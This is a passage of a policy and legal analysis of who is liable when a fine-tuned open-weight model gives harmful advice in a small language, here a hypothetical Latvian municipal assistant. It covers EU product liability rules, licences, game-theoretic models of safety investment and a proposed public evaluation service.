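A modifier can escape liability by proving that the harm came from a part of the product that the modification did not affect. This defence suits a repaired machine with an old motor and a new brake, but it fits a neural network poorly because continued pre-training usually changes every parameter, and even a small LoRA add-on changes the whole model's behaviour.

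### Tracing the fault to one model

Hacker and Holweg suggest dividing responsibility by testing whether the original model also produces the harmful answer. If it does not, the modification caused the answer and the adapter alone is liable. If it does in a statistically significant number of cases, the original developer is liable. If the adapter made an existing fault worse, both are liable. Hacker and Holweg also propose a voluntary archive of original models so that experts can run this comparison years later. Open weights already make the comparison fairly easy, provided that someone has kept the right version.

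Suppose experts put the resident's question to each model 200 times in Latvian. The adapted model gives the dangerous answer 30 times and the original 4 times. Adaptation added most of the danger, but the original model already had some, so a court could hold both developers responsible and then divide the compensation between them.

For small languages, this comparison can mislead. The original model may give no dangerous answers in Latvian only because its Latvian is too poor to follow, as happened with the untuned model in the Hausa experiment. If it approves the same drug combination in 30 of 200 English answers, the error was already in the original model, and adaptation only made it readable in Latvian. Testing only in Latvian would make the firm look entirely to blame. A fairer comparison would use both languages and also test the instructions and filters that the firm placed around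 the model.

### What the resident has to prove

The claimant must prove the harm, the defect and the link between them, but not that anyone was careless. Several rules make this easier. A court can order the firm to disclose evidence, and under the Latvian bill the firm may have to compile new documents from material it holds. The court can presume a defect if the firm refuses, or after an obvious malfunction or a breach of compulsory safety requirements. The court presumes the link when the defect typically causes that kind of harm.

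The most useful rule for AI cases applies when technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove a defect or its link to the harm. The claimant then has to show only that the defect or the link was likely, and the court presumes it. The firm can contest each presumption. The Latvian note gives machine learning as an example of such complexity, and says that a claimant can show that proof is difficult without explaining how the AI system works.

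The gap in the AI Act weakens this part of the law as well. Because no rule required the firm to test its assistant in Latvian, a missing test is not a breach of the Act from which a court could presume a defect. The Act also does not require logs for an ordinary system, so no record of the conversation may exist. A resident who took a screenshot is in a much stronger position than one who remembers roughly what the assistant told him. Dated test results in Latvian would give the firm evidence to rebut a presumption that it could otherwise contest only with its word.

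One of the two remaining defences lets a manufacturer off if the best scientific and technical knowledge available at the time could not have revealed the defect. What this firm knew is irrelevant. The defence should fail here, because researchers have shown since 2023 that harmless fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals, and anyone with a list of common drug interactions could have found this fault in an afternoon. Finland's draft omits this defence, according to Covington.

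The resident's own conduct is a greater threat to his claim, since a court may reduce or refuse compensation if he was negligent. In comments on the bill (TAP portāls, *Atzinumi 26-TA-668*), Latvia's justice ministry worried that a producer could rather easily escape all liability by pointing to formal failings by the injured person. It asked for clearer criteria, or for a limit on complete exemption where the defect is serious. The bill's wording matters here because the firm will say that any sensible person checks with a pharmacist. A third party's conduct, such as a neighbour telling him that the assistant was reliable, does not reduce the firm's liability.

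An injured person has three years to sue from the day they knew, or should have known, of the harm, the defect and who was responsible. The claim normally expires ten years after the product went on the market, or after 25 years for injuries that appear slowly. A substantial modification restarts the ten-year period.

### Two proposals for fine-tuned models

Hacker and Holweg want the AI Act and product liability law to use the same idea of substantial modification, so that a change that makes someone a model's provider under the Act also makes them its manufacturer. They argue that the liability directive refers to product safety law for the meaning of the term, and that the AI Act's definition takes precedence because the Act is the more specific safety law for AI. Under their approach, a small firm would have to answer one question about its modification instead of two.

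The proposal works only with Hacker and Holweg's hybrid test for providers, under which new risks also count. If courts linked the two laws but used only the Commission's compute threshold, a company that adapted a model but stayed below the one-third threshold would be neither the provider nor the manufacturer of the modified model. The resident could still sue the Riga firm, because it built the assistant. But a company that only sold the adapted model to other businesses could fall outside product liability. Elsewhere in the paper, Hacker and Holweg write that such companies may be liable whether or not they are providers, which fits a one-way link better than the one-to-one match they propose.

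The definition they want to borrow also fits this case badly. It depends on whether a change went beyond what was foreseen in the original conformity assessment, but only high-risk systems need such an assessment, and the municipal assistant never had one. A Latvian court would more naturally use the fallback in the national bill and ask whether the risk profile changed.

Their review of risks also has a practical weakness. They expect well-chosen industrial data to raise no major concerns and data full of bias or hate speech to raise many. Yet training on ordinary instructions can also undo a model's refusals, and inspecting the data would not reveal that danger. Running the same tests on the original and the modified model, which they also recommend, would reveal it. They allow small firms a lighter review based on templates but hold them to the same standard of liability.

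Zhang (2026), in *Liability for Third-Party Fine-Tuning*, argues that current law wrongly treats fine-tuning as ordinary use of a model, when it changes what the model will and won't do. Liability should therefore depend on the ability to control that change instead of on product categories. Zhang also proposes a duty of care that lasts as long as the fine-tuned model is in use, separate liability for training data, an objective standard for which new abilities the fine-tuner should have foreseen, and mandatory risk disclosure and record-keeping.

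The theory describes the Riga case well. The risks Zhang identifies include a mismatch between a model and the place where someone deploys it, and liability split among so many parties that nobody clearly bears it. The theory's focus on a model's behavioural limits also covers lost refusals, which capability tests miss. Compulsory records would supply the evidence the resident lacks.

But control is an uncertain guide. The firm could change every parameter of the model, yet it could not know which refusals its training would damage, because it had no access to the original developer's safety data. Defining control as the power to alter the model gives a student who fine-tunes one over a weekend as much of it as a company, while defining it as the ability to predict the result might mean that nobody has enough. Hacker and Holweg's approach can build on an existing directive, whereas most of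 Zhang's would need new legislation. The practical difference is small for the resident, since both approaches make the firm liable. It matters more to the firm, because Zhang's duty of care would oblige it to keep checking the assistant after the sale.

### Negligence and the directive that the Commission withdrew

Where product liability does not apply, an injured person can sue for negligence under national law but has to prove that someone failed to take reasonable care. Latvia's Civil Law gives a general right to compensation for wrongful harm, including moral harm, and the new bill leaves that right in place.

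The standard of reasonable care depends on how much each party controls. The measures Hacker and Holweg list are filters, testing in proportion to the amount of training, sample checks of the output, and a procedure for removing harmful answers. They expect courts to borrow standards from the AI Act even for systems that are not high-risk. In some countries a breach of the Act could itself support a claim, because the Act protects individuals as well as the public. Such a claim does not help the resident much if the firm's only duty under the Act was to disclose that the assistant is an AI.

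The resident would do better to show what a careful firm could have done. The research on lost refusals is public, and a small team can write and grade 200 local test questions for a few thousand euros. The municipality is harder to fault for the first accident if it asked sensible questions before buying. But if a nurse had reported a dangerous answer a month earlier, and the municipality had neither told the firm nor switched off health questions, the resident would have a strong case against it. Latvia's separate rules on compensation by public authorities may apply to that claim, but the warning would matter under those rules too.

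In 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to help with such claims. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's fault had caused what the AI did. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. The withdrawal matters most for people whom an AI system has defamed or discriminated against, because product liability does not cover those harms and they usually have to prove fault or causation. Hacker and Holweg want the proposal revived.

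### Rulings so far

The closest court decisions concern companies' liability for their own services. In 2013 Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that Google could be liable for defamatory suggestions in its search box once it knew about them. Hacker and Holweg argue that the principle extends to language models and to those who fine-tune them. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its website chatbot gave them wrong information about refunds. The tribunal rejected the idea that the chatbot was responsible for its own words.

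A German court went further in June 2026, when it held Google liable for false statements in its AI search summaries. According to Schneier's *AI and Liability* (2026), Google argued that users can check the summaries themselves and know not to trust AI blindly. The court rejected both points and called the summaries "above all an expression of Google's business activities". A municipality that puts an assistant on its official website could face a similar ruling, although it is not a business.

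None of these rulings divides responsibility between the company that trained a model and the one that fine-tuned it. Hacker and Holweg answer that question by analogy and cite no judgment that decides it. Their predictions about adapters are therefore plausible extensions of existing law, and a court could decide the first contested case differently.

### What a licence can shift

The licence that came with the weights governs relations between the original developer and the firm. The table compares three licences that small-language developers have used.

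| Licence | Limits on use that bear on health advice | Warranty | If the resident sues the original developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apache 2.0 (Qwen3, Prelude) | None | None | The firm must reimburse it only for claims that arise from guarantees the firm itself gave |
| Llama 3.1 licence | No unlicensed medical practice; known dangers must be disclosed to users | None | The firm must cover claims arising from its use or distribution of the model |
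| Gemma terms (Gemma 3) | No misleading claims of expertise in health; limits must pass to later recipients | None | No general promise to reimburse |

All three licences provide the model "as is" and exclude most of the original developer's liability to the firm. If the model contains no information about Latvian medicines, the firm can't normally recover its losses from the developer. Apache 2.0 includes an exception for cases where mandatory law overrides the exclusion, such as deliberate or grossly negligent acts.

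The resident did not agree to any of these terms. Under the Latvian bill, no contract can limit or exclude liability towards an injured person, so neither the firm nor Meta can use Meta's disclaimer against his claim. The licence determines which company ultimately bears the loss. Suppose he wins €80,000 and the court holds both companies liable. If he collects it from Meta, the Llama licence lets Meta demand it back from the firm. If he collects it from the firm, the disclaimer makes it hard for the firm to recover anything from Meta. The firm therefore pays in both cases, unless it goes bankrupt, in which case Meta bears whatever the firm cannot repay.

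Limits on use work differently, because breaking them can end the right to use the model. An assistant that accidentally gives medical advice is probably not practising medicine without a licence, but a firm that sold it as a virtual doctor would breach the limits and be in trouble with regulators. The requirement to disclose known dangers matters more here. If the firm's own tests had shown unsafe answers about medicines and it didn't disclose them, it would have broken the Llama terms, even though the AI Act required no such warning.

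A 2025 version of NVIDIA's Open Model License terminated the rights of anyone who weakened a safety guardrail in the model without providing a similar one. If trained refusals count as a guardrail, a developer could lose its rights by training the model on harmless Latvian text and failing to notice that the refusals had weakened. The clause gives adapters a reason to test for this, but NVIDIA would have to discover the breach and decide to act on it.

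The contract between the firm and the municipality can do more than the licence. Каприця expects European customers to pass their own obligations on to suppliers, and considers this a greater risk to most Ukrainian service companies than regulators are. The municipality could demand a Latvian safety test before launch, six months of logs, a contact for complaints and the right to switch the assistant off. These terms would fill the gap in the AI Act for this one purchase. The municipality could also ask the firm to cover any compensation the municipality has to pay, but a firm of ten people could cover only as much as they or their insurer can afford.

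In return, EU law lets a small firm that supplies software as a component agree with the manufacturer of the finished product that the manufacturer will not seek reimbursement from it. This could help the Riga firm if the municipality launched the assistant as its own product and counted as the manufacturer. Latvia's bill includes the rule, but the German and Slovak drafts leave it out. According to Germany's explanatory note, the rule is unnecessary because contract law already allows such agreements. Even with such an agreement, the resident can still sue the firm.

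### If a university gives the model away

Now suppose a Latvian university adapts the model, publishes the weights under Apache 2.0 and earns nothing from them. Like the firm, it has no duty under the AI Act to test the model. It faces much less product liability risk than the firm, because the Latvian bill does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside commercial activity. The bill excludes such software because it never goes "on the market" in the legal sense. The same reasoning might cover a non-commercial release under a more restrictive licence, but this is less certain.

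If the Riga firm downloads the university's model and sells an assistant built on it, the firm is liable for the model's defects and the university is not, even if the firm did none of the training. The firm also has no claim under Apache 2.0 against the people who did. Before selling anything, the firm would be wise to ask which tests the university ran in Latvian.

The resident is worst placed to claim compensation when the municipality's own staff download the model and build the assistant. The municipality then becomes the provider of the system under the AI Act. Under product liability law, however, the resident may have no manufacturer to sue, because the university acted non-commercially and a free municipal service may not count as commercial either. The resident may still be able to sue the original developer, but only if the fault was already in its model.

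| Who adapts the model | Who builds the assistant | Likely manufacturer | Main obstacle for the resident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm | Firm, under its own name | Firm | The firm may be unable to pay |
| Firm | Firm, to the municipality's order and under its name | Municipality, with the firm liable for its component | Whether a free municipal service is commercial |
| University, free of charge | Firm, under its own name | Firm | The firm may be unable to pay |
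| University, free of charge | Municipality | Perhaps nobody | He may have to prove fault |

In the last case he could still try to claim under Latvia's rule on services that affect health, or sue for negligence. A court would be slow to blame a university that published its test results and warned that it had not checked medical answers. It would have less sympathy if the university had advertised the model as safe for public services without testing it. The municipality would have the weakest defence, since its staff chose an untested model, put it in front of the public and could have asked a local pharmacist to try it first.

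## How the placing of duties changes the effort put into safety

Nobody in the Riga case had a duty to test the assistant's answers in Latvian. A lawmaker could place such a duty on the original developer, the adapting developer or both. Placing it on one can change how much the other spends on safety. Researchers study these effects with game-theoretic models in which each company pursues its own profit and anticipates what the others will do.

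### A safety floor that lowers safety

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, describe a game between an original developer and an adapting developer. A regulator first announces a minimum level of safety for one or both of them. The two companies then agree how to split the revenue. The original developer brings the model to safety level s₀, and the adapting developer raises it to s₁. If either walks away, both get nothing. In the simplest version, their payoffs are

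original developer: δ × r × s₁ − c₀ × s₀²

adapting developer: (1 − δ) × r × s₁ − c₁ × (s₁ − s₀)²

where δ is the original developer's share of the revenue, r is the revenue that each unit of safety brings in, and c₀ and c₁ set the cost of safety work. The squares mean that each further improvement costs more than the last.

Suppose r, c₀ and c₁ all equal 1 and the companies split revenue equally. Without rules, each company adds 0.25 units of safety, because adding more would cost it more than its half of the extra revenue, so the product's total safety is 0.5.

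Now suppose the regulator requires the adapting developer alone to reach a safety level of 0.49, which the product already exceeds. The original developer can then stop all safety work, because its partner has to reach 0.49 to sell anything. Doing so alone costs the adapting developer 0.240, which is less than its half of the revenue, 0.245, so it complies. The original developer earns 0.245 for no effort, up from 0.188, and safety falls to 0.49.

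| Floor | Original developer adds | Adapting developer adds | Final safety | Original developer earns | Adapting developer earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.49 on the adapting developer | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 1 on the adapting developer | 0.29 | 0.71 | 1 | 0.414 | 0 |
| 0.5 on the original developer, 1 on the adapting developer | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

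If the companies split the revenue equally, any floor between 0.375 and 0.5 backfires in this way, and a floor near the lower end of that range reduces safety by almost a quarter. If they can renegotiate the split once they know the floor, the original developer takes 88 percent of the revenue and does half the work, but safety still ends at 0.49. Laufer and colleagues prove that, with costs of this form, some weak floor on the adapting developer backfires whenever both companies receive part of the revenue.

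Floors on both companies leave both better off than no rules at all, because they require effort that neither company could trust the other to make. The companies could have agreed to add 0.5 each without a regulator, but each would gain by cutting back, since it pays the full cost of its own effort and gets only half the revenue from it.

However, the third row weakens the case for regulating both developers, because a strong floor on the adapting developer alone produces the same level of safety. The original developer then contributes just enough to keep its partner in business and takes all the profit. In this example, adding a floor for the original developer only changes how the two developers divide the cost.

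### When adapting developers compete

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, finds no backfiring in a model with several competing firms. Tsoy works at INSAIT, which made BgGPT. The firms pay a provider for access to its model and bear the cost of accidents, such as lost reputation or fines. A firm's protection depends on

k + n^ρ

where k is the number of safety examples it collects itself, n is the number the provider collects, and ρ, between 0 and 1, measures how well the provider's examples carry over to the firm's task. Each firm has a target, the total beyond which another example would cost more than it saves, and supplies whatever the provider has not. If the target is 100 and ρ is 0.5, then 2,500 examples from the provider count as 50 and the firm adds 50. If ρ is 0.25, they count as only 7 and the firm must add 93. A small-language firm is probably closer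 to the second case, since English safety training carries over only partly to other languages.

Tsoy attributes the difference from the backfiring result to the simpler cost formula in its own model, which also leaves out competition and detailed bargaining. A more specific reason, judging by the formulas, may be how the adapting developer responds when the original developer cuts back. In the backfiring game, an unregulated adapting developer adds the same 0.25 however little it receives, so the original developer loses revenue by cutting back. A floor forces the adapting developer to fill the gap, which makes cutting back profitable. Tsoy's firms fill the gap even without a floor, so a floor below their target changes nothing.

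Whether a weak minimum safety standard can backfire therefore depends on whether developers who adapt models make up for missing safety work. Many small-language developers probably do not, since few report safety tests.

Even in Tsoy's model, the provider may invest too little, because its fees capture only part of what its safety work is worth to the firms. A very strict minimum safety standard can also make firms stop using the provider's model or drive the provider out of the market.

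### Exemptions that reward openness

Small-language developers can adapt a model freely only if someone releases its weights. Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*, ask when legal exemptions persuade a developer to do so. A regulator sets a threshold θ on a scale of openness from 0 to 1, and a cost p that falls on any developer below it. The original developer chooses how open to be, and the adapting developer then decides how much to improve the model. Greater openness makes adaptation cheaper. It costs the original developer licence revenue but brings some reputation and saves on hosting. Meeting the threshold pays if

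p ≥ θ × [(δ − ε − c) × a₁ + a₀]

Here a₀ is the original model's performance, which also sets the cost of documenting and releasing it, and a₁ is the adapted model's performance. δ is the revenue share that a closed model would earn, ε the reputational gain and c the hosting cost. With θ and δ at 0.5, ε at 0.2, c at 0.1 and both performance figures at 1, the exemption must be worth at least 0.6. If both performance figures double, it must be worth at least 1.2. The maker of a strong model may therefore need a more valuable exemption than the maker of a weak one.

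If the penalty p is too low, the developer keeps its model closed and pays the penalty, so the rule adds costs without making the model open. If the penalty and the threshold are both very high, the developer may leave the market. Between these extremes, opening a weak model can benefit both companies, while opening a strong one mostly shifts income from the original developer to the adapting developer.

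The AI Act's open-source exemption mainly saves developers the cost of documentation, which is at most about €30,000 in the estimates above. That is far too little to sway Google or Alibaba, so they must release weights for other reasons, such as reputation or attracting customers. Qiu and colleagues do not model safety, but their formula implies that a costly safety duty would also make keeping weights closed more attractive if it applied only when a developer releases them.

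### Subsidies and competition

Qian, Mehra and Liu (2025), in *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation*, study whether policy helps the people who buy AI products. Two competing firms prepare data and send it to a provider, which fine-tunes its model on that data and charges them for training and use. The provider sets its fees, then the firms choose how much data to prepare, and then they set their prices. Preparing V units of data costs a firm c_V × V², and training on them costs the provider c_F × V².

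Stronger price competition helps consumers only when the sum c_F + 2c_V is high. When it is low, firms respond to lower prices by preparing less data, and consumers lose more from the drop in quality than they save. Computing subsidies are worth their cost only when the sum is low and the subsidy is not too large. Stronger competition on quality, for instance through a ban on exaggerated claims, always helps consumers but reduces firms' profits.

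Clean text and native-speaking editors are scarce in small languages, so c_V is probably high. Under the model, subsidising computing alone would then seem to be poor value, but the model excludes benefits such as keeping a language in use. Qian and colleagues measure quality and price, not safety. Competition on quality would improve safety only if buyers could see which product was safer.

### What survives when the weights are free

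Google gets no share of the revenue when a firm in Riga sells an assistant built on Gemma, and it may not know that the firm exists. In the backfiring game, δ is therefore zero. The theorem no longer applies, because a company with no stake in the product gains nothing by leaving work to others. When the original developer takes a small share, only a narrow range of floors backfires. At a share of 10 percent, only floors between 0.475 and 0.5 lower safety.

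A double floor also no longer benefits both companies, because a floor only adds costs for an original developer that earns nothing from the product.

A floor can still drive out the adapting developer, and the danger is greater in a small market. If the original developer has already brought the model to 0.25 for its own customers, and the adapting developer keeps all the revenue from the adapted version, then with r at 1 the adapting developer brings the model to 0.75 without a floor and could meet any floor up to about 1.46. In a market a tenth of that size, it brings the model only to 0.30 and gives up at any floor above about 0.47. The same floor could therefore add nothing to a German firm's costs but cause a Latvian product to be dropped.

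Tsoy's model supports the same conclusion. In the model, a provider that charges no fees has no reason to invest in safety beyond the starting level, but the firms still pursue their own target, which rises with market size. If accidents fall in inverse proportion to safety data, the target rises with the square root of market size, so a market a hundredth of the size supports a tenth of the safety data. A subsidy covering three quarters of the cost of each example would then double the amount of data. This makes a stronger case for subsidising safety examples than for stricter fines, which also increase investment but reduce profits that are already thin.

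In the model of Qian and colleagues, competition on price leads firms to prepare less data, and competition on quality leads them to prepare more. This holds at any fixed upstream fee, including zero, so it also applies to open-weight models offered without a fee. In the original model, the provider also adjusts its fees in response to competition, which determines when price competition helps consumers. Without fees, the provider can't respond this way.

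Fine-tuning experiments show that a developer adapting a model can lower its safety without noticing. The backfiring game assumes that this developer can only keep or raise the safety level it receives, which is wrong whether or not the weights are free. The original developer's safety score before release may therefore be a poor guide to the safety of the final product, and a safety floor protects users only if it applies to that product. The game-theoretic models also assume that everyone can measure safety, which is the hardest part of the work in Latvian.

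### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply

A long-standing principle in the economics of accident law is that liability should fall on whoever can reduce the expected harm at the lowest cost. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies this principle to AI and adds that, where several parties can each reduce harm, any party that faces no liability will invest too little in reducing it.

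*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) points out that original developers know how their models tend to fail but not how others will use them. The firms that customise the models are often smaller and less skilled, but they work where the harm occurs. The party that can prevent a harm at the lowest cost therefore differs from one harm to the next. An original developer can make refusals harder to erase in every later adaptation by doing the work once, but only someone who reads Latvian can tell whether a model adapted to Latvian gives the right crisis number.

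*Governing AI Agents* (2025) would consider both which company is better able to prevent harm and which has more resources to remedy it. These can be different companies. The Riga firm was better placed to find the warfarin error, but Google could pay the damages far more easily.

*The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (2023) proposes making developers and deployers jointly liable, including for open-source AI, and letting developers avoid liability only if they disclose enough about what went into the model. For small languages, useful disclosure would include which languages the original safety tuning covered. The proposal's weakness is that companies that give their weights away would take on risk without income, and might stop releasing them.

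Where nobody can prove each company's share of the harm, *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) suggests borrowing from American law on polluted sites, under which each contributor has to show that its share is smaller. It also suggests pooled funds like the one for vaccine injuries, which pays about 60 percent of its awards through settlements with no finding that the vaccine was to blame. A fund would help an injured resident whose supplier has gone bankrupt. But if every firm pays the same amount, careful firms subsidise careless ones, so payments would have to depend on testing.

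### Duties on original developers

Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, expect that rules for original developers will have to cover the risks of later modification. The options they list include vetting customers, monitoring how they use a model and restricting fine-tuning. They concede that many such duties are impractical for open models.

The useful duties are those a developer can carry out before release. It could fine-tune its own model on harmless data, measure how many refusals remain and publish the result. Fine-tuning on 100 examples costs almost nothing. It could also publish its safety examples, and release both the base and the instruction-tuned versions so that adapting developers can use the chat vector.

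The best objection to placing new duties on original developers is that they may respond by closing their models or excluding Europe, which would hurt small languages most. This is a good reason to keep the duties cheap and independent of language. For example, Google can test how well Gemma's refusals survive fine-tuning without employing any Latvian speakers. But under the openness model, a company might withhold its weights to avoid a duty to guarantee safe answers in every language.

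### Duties on adapting developers

Williams and colleagues would start with voluntary guidance and regulate adapting developers only if harm from modified models makes it necessary. Under the test they sketch, the original model must already fall under the rules, and the adapting developer must either have knowingly and significantly altered the model's safeguards or have another reason to believe that its changes created unacceptable risk. A developer that meets the test would have to register and show either that the risk had not risen to an unacceptable level or that new safeguards controlled it.

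A rule that applies only to developers who knowingly alter a model's safeguards would miss most small-language adaptations. A team that trains a model on ordinary Latvian text does not intend to alter its safeguards, and will not know it has done so unless it tests the result. The rule therefore gives the team a reason not to test. Because research on how adapted models lose refusals is public, a regulator could argue that every developer who adapts a model has reason to suspect a problem, but then the rule would cover nearly all of them.

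A simpler duty would require whoever sells a product to run a standard test in its users' language and publish the score. This would also cover models trained in turn by several firms, because the seller would test the final version.

The main objection is that the firms involved are numerous and weak. Williams and colleagues cite a count of more than 900,000 models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Many are apparently modified versions of others. A regulator could not check them all, and small firms might ignore the rule or leave the market. Limiting the duty to commercial products would exempt most of those models. Firms could also afford to comply if someone else has written the test, since grading the answers would cost only about €1,600.

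### Sharing the tests

Writing a local test takes about 50 hours and grading the answers takes 40, by the earlier estimates, so five groups that each did both for Latvian would spend 450 hours in total. If they shared one test, they would spend 250 hours, and buyers could compare the results.

However, each group may wait for another to write the test, and once a test is public, developers can train on it until their scores mean little. Public funders can solve the first problem, since most of the projects surveyed earlier had public support. A supercomputing centre could require every team that receives free computing hours to contribute 50 requests in its language. Having someone other than the developers keep half of the requests secret would limit training on the test.

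### A public evaluation service

A university or public agency could hold the secret requests and grade the models. Writing 200 requests in each of the 24 official EU languages would take 1,200 hours, and grading ten models a year in every language would take another 9,600. At €40 an hour, the first year would cost about €430,000, excluding management and computing. That is less than half the market value of the computing time that Tilde won for one model. Unlike a duty on firms, the service would not drive anyone out of a small market. It would also let buyers see how safe the models are, which would give firms a reason to compete on safety.

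Careless firms could avoid a voluntary service, but customers could then refuse to buy from them. The municipality in the Riga case, for example, could have required a recent score in Latvian before buying an assistant. Public bodies are probably among the largest buyers of software in small languages.

A government might also use the service to mark criticism of itself as harmful. The disputes over Thai prompts about the monarchy show this risk. Publishing the grading rules and letting a university in another country re-grade a sample would make such abuse easier to detect.
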